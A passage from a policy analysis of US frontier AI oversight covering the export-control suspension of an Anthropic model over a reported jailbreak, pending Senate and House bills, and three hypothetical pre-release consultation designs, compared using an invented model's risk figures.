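It is also unclear who assessed the risk before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to. If CAISI had found the original safeguards weak, publishing a summary of its findings would have answered much of the criticism.

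### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics from different political camps think the government now licenses frontier models in practice. On the day of OpenAI's preview, the Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release. A developer that doesn't know the requirements can't tell which safeguards to build, so it has to keep asking officials what they want.

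*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argued that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. It warned that a president could use unwritten rules to favour friends, for example by giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

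The White House replies that testing is voluntary and that Executive Order 14409 bars mandatory licensing. Kessler's testimony makes this hard to accept at face value. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's process.

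An intervention can be justified even if the process behind it was bad. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, found the government's case persuasive. If officials thought foreigners might get dangerous hacking help, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. The Center for American Progress also accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

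The case for suspending access before investigating depends on how long the investigation takes. If a jailbreak might let thousands of people attack hospitals, it is reasonable to take the model offline for a few days to find out. Amazon's report described particular flaws and prompts, which CAISI could probably have tried on Fable and its competitors within days. A law could allow an emergency suspension of, say, five days, after which the regulator would have to publish its evidence or lift the order.

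Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process, but that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Its objection to the recall is strong if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

### Legal limits on blocking access

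Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can do this through a private letter to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

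The second ground concerns particular countries, yet the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including US allies. It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

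Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether access to a model might amount to releasing its technology, since a foreign company could ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking particular answers, but it is a weaker basis for restricting the whole model.

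There is also a First Amendment argument, since a model produces text that people read. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can outweigh this protection. The argument seems stronger for a model's answers than for its parameters, which nobody can read as prose. But a court might still treat an answer containing working attack code more like a tool than an opinion.

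The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside on related grounds. The American company, which has employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that Fable counts as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions. Lutnick relied on export law, which has no identical protection, though it exempts some widely published software.

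Such a case is hard to win. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger therefore generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court little to decide. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had agreed to a request.

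### The Senate draft and its rivals

The Senate talks that produced the duty-of-care draft involved Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan, the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its models. If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

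If the government can block a release and leave the developer to sue, the model may stay off the market during the case. Thirty days of litigation would cost the developer in the earlier example $300 million, even if it won. Under Anthropic's October draft, a judge would instead decide whether to stop the release. That protects the developer better, but a dangerous model could be released before the judge ruled unless the court could issue a temporary order within hours.

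Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the talks had stalled without an agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session after the November election. Trump had also suggested that existing powers were enough.

By early December, attention had moved from the Cruz and Klobuchar draft to other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones, not including that draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.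 Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, longer than many models stay on the market.

The third is the revised FRONTIER Act. The July version had a clear appeal process for emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Federal officials could not have used any other power, including export law, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

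Under the July text, violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a developer that loses $10 million each day a model is offline, the maximum fine for a single violation would only cancel out the gain from ignoring the order. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, which would probably deter the developer's executives more than the fine.

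## One release taken through three possible designs

Suppose a legislature is choosing between three designs for a consultation law, and the developer of the invented model could release it on 1 March. The developer assumes that its safeguards never all fail together, so it estimates the residual risk at 1.8 expected deaths a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that they all fail together, the residual risk is about 10.7 expected deaths a year. Each design sets the threshold at 10 expected deaths a year and gives the regulator 45 days to answer.

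### Design A: consult if the developer's own estimate is above the line

Design A is the GDPR's rule with a numerical threshold added. The developer's residual risk of 1.8 is below the threshold of 10, so it files nothing. No review period starts, and the regulator may not know about the model. The developer decides alone and releases the model to everyone on 1 March.

A more careful developer with an identical model might allow for its safeguards failing together and arrive at 10.7. It would have to send the regulator its assessment and wait for advice, though it could go ahead if it heard nothing by 15 April. The final decision would still be its own. Design A therefore delays the more careful developer but not the other.

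Design A gives the right result if the developer's figure of 1.8 is correct. If the figure is wrong, the public gets a model whose risk is above the legal threshold, and probably nobody finds out. Safeguards with a 5% annual chance of joint failure fail together about once in 20 years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

### Design B: review every model above a capability threshold

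Under Design B, the regulator reviews every model whose danger without safeguards exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10 added deaths a year, this model, at 180, is far above it. The developer submits the model, its test results and a description of its safeguards. The review period starts when the submission is complete, which here is 1 March, and the regulator decides whether to allow the release. As with new chemicals in the United States, the developer has to keep waiting if the regulator doesn't respond.

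If the reviewers conclude that the safeguards will hold, they allow a full release on 15 April. If they think a 5% chance of joint failure is realistic, they limit the biology features to vetted laboratories. Either decision will be on time only if the regulator keeps up with its work. In the earlier queue example, with ten models a year and one review team, the average wait was 168 days, which would move the release to 16 August.

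OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a milder version. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before release and recommend changes. The developer would still decide, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline prevents an endless wait, but if CAISI were understaffed, models could be released before it had finished evaluating them. OpenAI partly allows for this by starting the duty only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.

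The United States already has one component of Design B, the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory regime could use the benchmark.

If the developer is right, Design B causes a needless 45-day delay, which costs $241 million on the earlier figures. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that developers have only a few months after a release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, a 45-day review uses up more than a third of it. Ball has since joined OpenAI (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, The Cognitive Revolution), which has an interest in short reviews. If the developer is wrong, Design B corrects the mistake, provided the reviewers think to ask about joint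 failure.

### Design C: file above the threshold, consult if the range reaches the line

Design C uses both measures. A developer whose model crosses the capability threshold must file its residual-risk assessment, including a plausible range. The developer must consult the regulator only if the range reaches 10. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) recommends using compute thresholds in a similar way, as a filter that leads to further scrutiny.

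The developer files on 1 March. Its best estimate is still 1.8, but the range has to include any chance of joint failure that its evidence can't rule out. If the evidence can't rule out chances up to 10%, the range runs from 1.8 to 19.6. The filing therefore becomes a consultation, and the 45 days run from 1 March. The regulator can allow a full release or restrict the biology features, as under Design B. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer may open those features to vetted laboratories but not to the public.

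Designs B and C differ in how they treat a better-protected model. Suppose another developer has a model with the same biology skills, plus a backup safeguard that works independently of the filters. The developer can show that the chance of both failing together is at most 2%, so the model's range is 1.8 to 5.4. Under Design C, the regulator has ten days to question this, and if it raises no objection, the developer can release the model on 11 March. Under Design B, the model would wait until 15 April like the first one, despite the backup.

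Design C's weak point is that the developer draws up the range. The first developer could assert that the chance of joint failure is at most 3%, file a range of 1.8 to 7.1, and avoid consultation. The regulator would at least have the claim on file and ten days to challenge it. A separate estimate from an assigned assessor would make that challenge easier.

Anthropic's June framework is the closest existing proposal. At least every six months, developers would publish an assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. An agency could act if the remaining risk was significant, or if the evaluator had too little time or access to judge it properly. But the framework would not require developers to wait before a release. Under one of its options, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk and would depend on the developer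 or the evaluator to identify the danger.

### The outcomes compared

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | Nothing | The model, test results and safeguards | Its risk assessment, with a range |
| When the clock starts | Never | 1 March, with a complete submission | 1 March, with a complete assessment |
| Who decides | The developer | The regulator | The regulator, because the range reaches 10 |
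| What silence means | Nothing, since nobody asked | No release | Biology features for vetted laboratories only |
| Result if the risk is 1.8 | Full release on 1 March | Full release on 15 April | Full release on 15 April |
| Result if the risk is 10.7 | Full release on 1 March | Restricted release on 15 April | Restricted release on 15 April |
| Error if the developer is right | None | Needless delay | Needless delay |
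| Error if the developer is wrong | Excess risk, probably unnoticed | Delay to the useful part of the release | The same |

We can compare the size of these errors by including the model's benefits. As before, a full release saves 100 lives a year through drug research, while restricting the biology features saves 95 and causes about one death, for a net 94. If the full release's residual risk is 1.8 deaths a year, it saves a net 98.2 lives and is the better choice. If the risk is 10.7, it saves a net 89.3, so the restricted release is better.

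| Net lives saved in the first year | If the risk is 1.8 | If the risk is 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release at once, as in Design A | 98.2 | 89.3 |
| 45-day review with no access meanwhile | 86.1 | 82.4 |
| 45-day review with access for vetted laboratories | 97.7 | 94.0 |

On these figures, a review that holds back the whole model does worse than Design A even when the developer is wrong, because 45 days without the research lead to more deaths than the later restriction prevents. If vetted laboratories have access during the review, the review leads to about 0.5 additional deaths when the developer is right and prevents 4.7 when the developer is wrong. It is then worthwhile if the developer has more than about a 10% chance of being wrong. For a model like this one, the rule on interim access matters more than the choice between Designs B and C.

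The calculation assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer. It also treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as no worse than ten certain deaths, which many people would dispute. A full hold would look much better for a model with no medical benefits, since the delay would cost mainly money.

### Whether approval suits AI at all

Designs B and C both let a regulator stop a release after examining test results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. They argue that the FDA's system depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

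A drug's molecule stays the same after a regulator approves it, but developers and their customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either step can change the risk. Anthropic's framework would require a new system card, the document reporting a model's tests and risks, when a model for general release is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Design C could use the same test to decide when a new filing is needed, though it would miss changes that customers make.

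Experience is also hard to pool when products keep changing. The FDA can get good statistics on liver damage because thousands of patients take the same pill. A regulator would need about 64 years of operation without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 4.6% a year, the level at which the estimate reaches 10. Twenty models running at once would provide that in just over three years, but only if they were comparable.

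Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish between harms that experts can list but can't assign probabilities to, and harms that nobody has imagined. They compare red teaming with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Design C can deal with unknown probabilities, because a developer that can't estimate one has to file a wide range and consult. But if honest developers can never narrow their ranges, they will all have to consult, and Design C will work like Design B but with more paperwork. None of the designs deals well with harms that nobody has imagined, since neither the developer nor the reviewer will look for them.

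Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep testing drugs after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that allowed a release on condition of monthly jailbreak reports could have the same trouble getting them.

Some of their observations favour AI regulation. Drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because their profits depend on its approval of their next products. Developers that release a model every few months would have at least as much reason. The largest training runs also need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

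Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of this proves that approval can't work. American drug regulation started in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. An AI regulator could similarly begin by collecting the assessments that Design C requires, then start holding releases once it had learned how to judge them. They acknowledge that the worst harms could happen while the regulator is still learning.

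### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to companies based on their size rather than the properties of their models. Its example is a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. A small but capable model from such a company would still be covered. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many larger models at coding but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under a California bill of that year.

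They also describe dangers that a review of one release would miss. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods. A company might combine a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Each of these two systems could have a residual risk well below 10 on its own.

Their best argument against triggers based on dangerous properties is that such triggers reward developers for not looking for those properties. Under Design C, a developer that never tests its model's biology skills never learns that the model has crossed the threshold. Design A is worse, because a developer that never studies joint failure can sincerely report 1.8. A law could fix this by requiring every developer above a certain size to run a set list of capability tests and file an assessment for any model that crosses the threshold.

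Current proposals mix the two approaches. Anthropic's framework covers developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, measured over three years.

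A company-based law must still determine whether this model may be released on 1 March. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what duties such a law would impose, but they accept that some would concern particular models. They also admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier.

Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that commercial pressure would rush any test or approval required before a launch. She would instead assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Reviewers would then see models that the company uses only internally, and could examine safeguards without a launch deadline. A review in January would still miss a filter that the developer weakened in February. The regulator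 could use quarterly reviews for safeguards that several models share, and check only the changes before a release.

### Liability or universal review

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. This is an advantage when no regulator foresaw the harm. At $10 million a life, 10.7 expected deaths a year amount to $107 million. A developer that expected to pay in full would gain by spending $20 million a year on a backup that halved the chance of joint failure, which would cut expected damages by about $45 million a year.

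But a single attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, and a developer with assets of $2 billion could pay only a fifth of that. Victims would also have to prove that the model had helped the attacker. A developer that overestimates its safeguards will also underestimate its liability, so it will still release the model on 1 March.

Lawmakers and their advisers disagree about how much liability there should be. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal by Ball to give developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits, when other people misuse their models. It would probably cover attacks like those in the invented example, because they involve misuse, but it would not cover harm from a model that escaped its developer's control. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues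 that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity. A consultation law needs that principle, or a developer could use the regulator's silence as a defence when victims sue.

Sexton, who wants mandatory review for every frontier model, objects that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Design A doesn't require this either. Design C requires it only for models whose range reaches the line, and a ten-day check of the others is no substitute for a full review.

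Universal review (Design B) is the better choice if the regulator has plenty of staff or if developers' ranges turn out to be unreliable, but it takes more work. If the ranges of five out of ten models reached the line, Design B would require ten 30-day reviews, or 300 days of work. Design C would require five of those reviews and five checks of about five working days each, or about 175 days. A legislature could start with Design C and have the regulator fully review a random sample of the models it would otherwise let through. If many of their ranges proved too narrow, the legislature could switch to Design B.

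Opponents of licensing may dislike these designs, but the Cato Institute (2026) already describes the voluntary American system as licensing in disguise. With a written trigger, developers would at least know when they had to consult the regulator.

### What the trigger can't settle

A residual-risk trigger can identify the releases that should wait for a second opinion, if developers report their uncertainty honestly. It can't establish that 10 deaths a year is the right threshold, and it gives the regulator no way to reverse a release that turns out to be a mistake.

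So far, under all three designs, the developer has kept the model on its own servers, where it can repair a filter or withdraw the biology features. If it publishes the weights instead, the invented model's residual risk is close to the full 180 deaths a year, because users can disable the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. It also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and which the company can't take back.

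An honest estimate of 180 expected deaths a year would require consultation even under Design A. But a line of 10 a year may be too lenient for open models. If regulators typically find a hidden flaw in a hosted model within six months, a model at the line would cause up to five expected deaths before the developer fixed it. An open model might stay useful to attackers for ten years, so the line would have to be 0.5 deaths a year to keep its total to five. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also says that open models need a different safety margin, but finds that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to them.

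A line that low would block the most dangerous open releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts this, arguing that developers should not release a model at all if they can't do so safely. American courts might not accept it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting an open release would be an administrative prior restraint, an official order that stops expression before publication. Courts rarely allow these. But Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights themselves, so the result of a legal challenge is hard to predict.

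A national law also can't stop a developer abroad from publishing an equivalent model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If an open equivalent of the invented model appeared after that interval, restricting the original would have saved two to five lives by then and would save few afterwards. Governments could strengthen their defences in the meantime, but according to Anthropic's framework, the most important ones, such as medical stockpiles and disease surveillance, take years to build. Governments would need to start well before any developer files an assessment.
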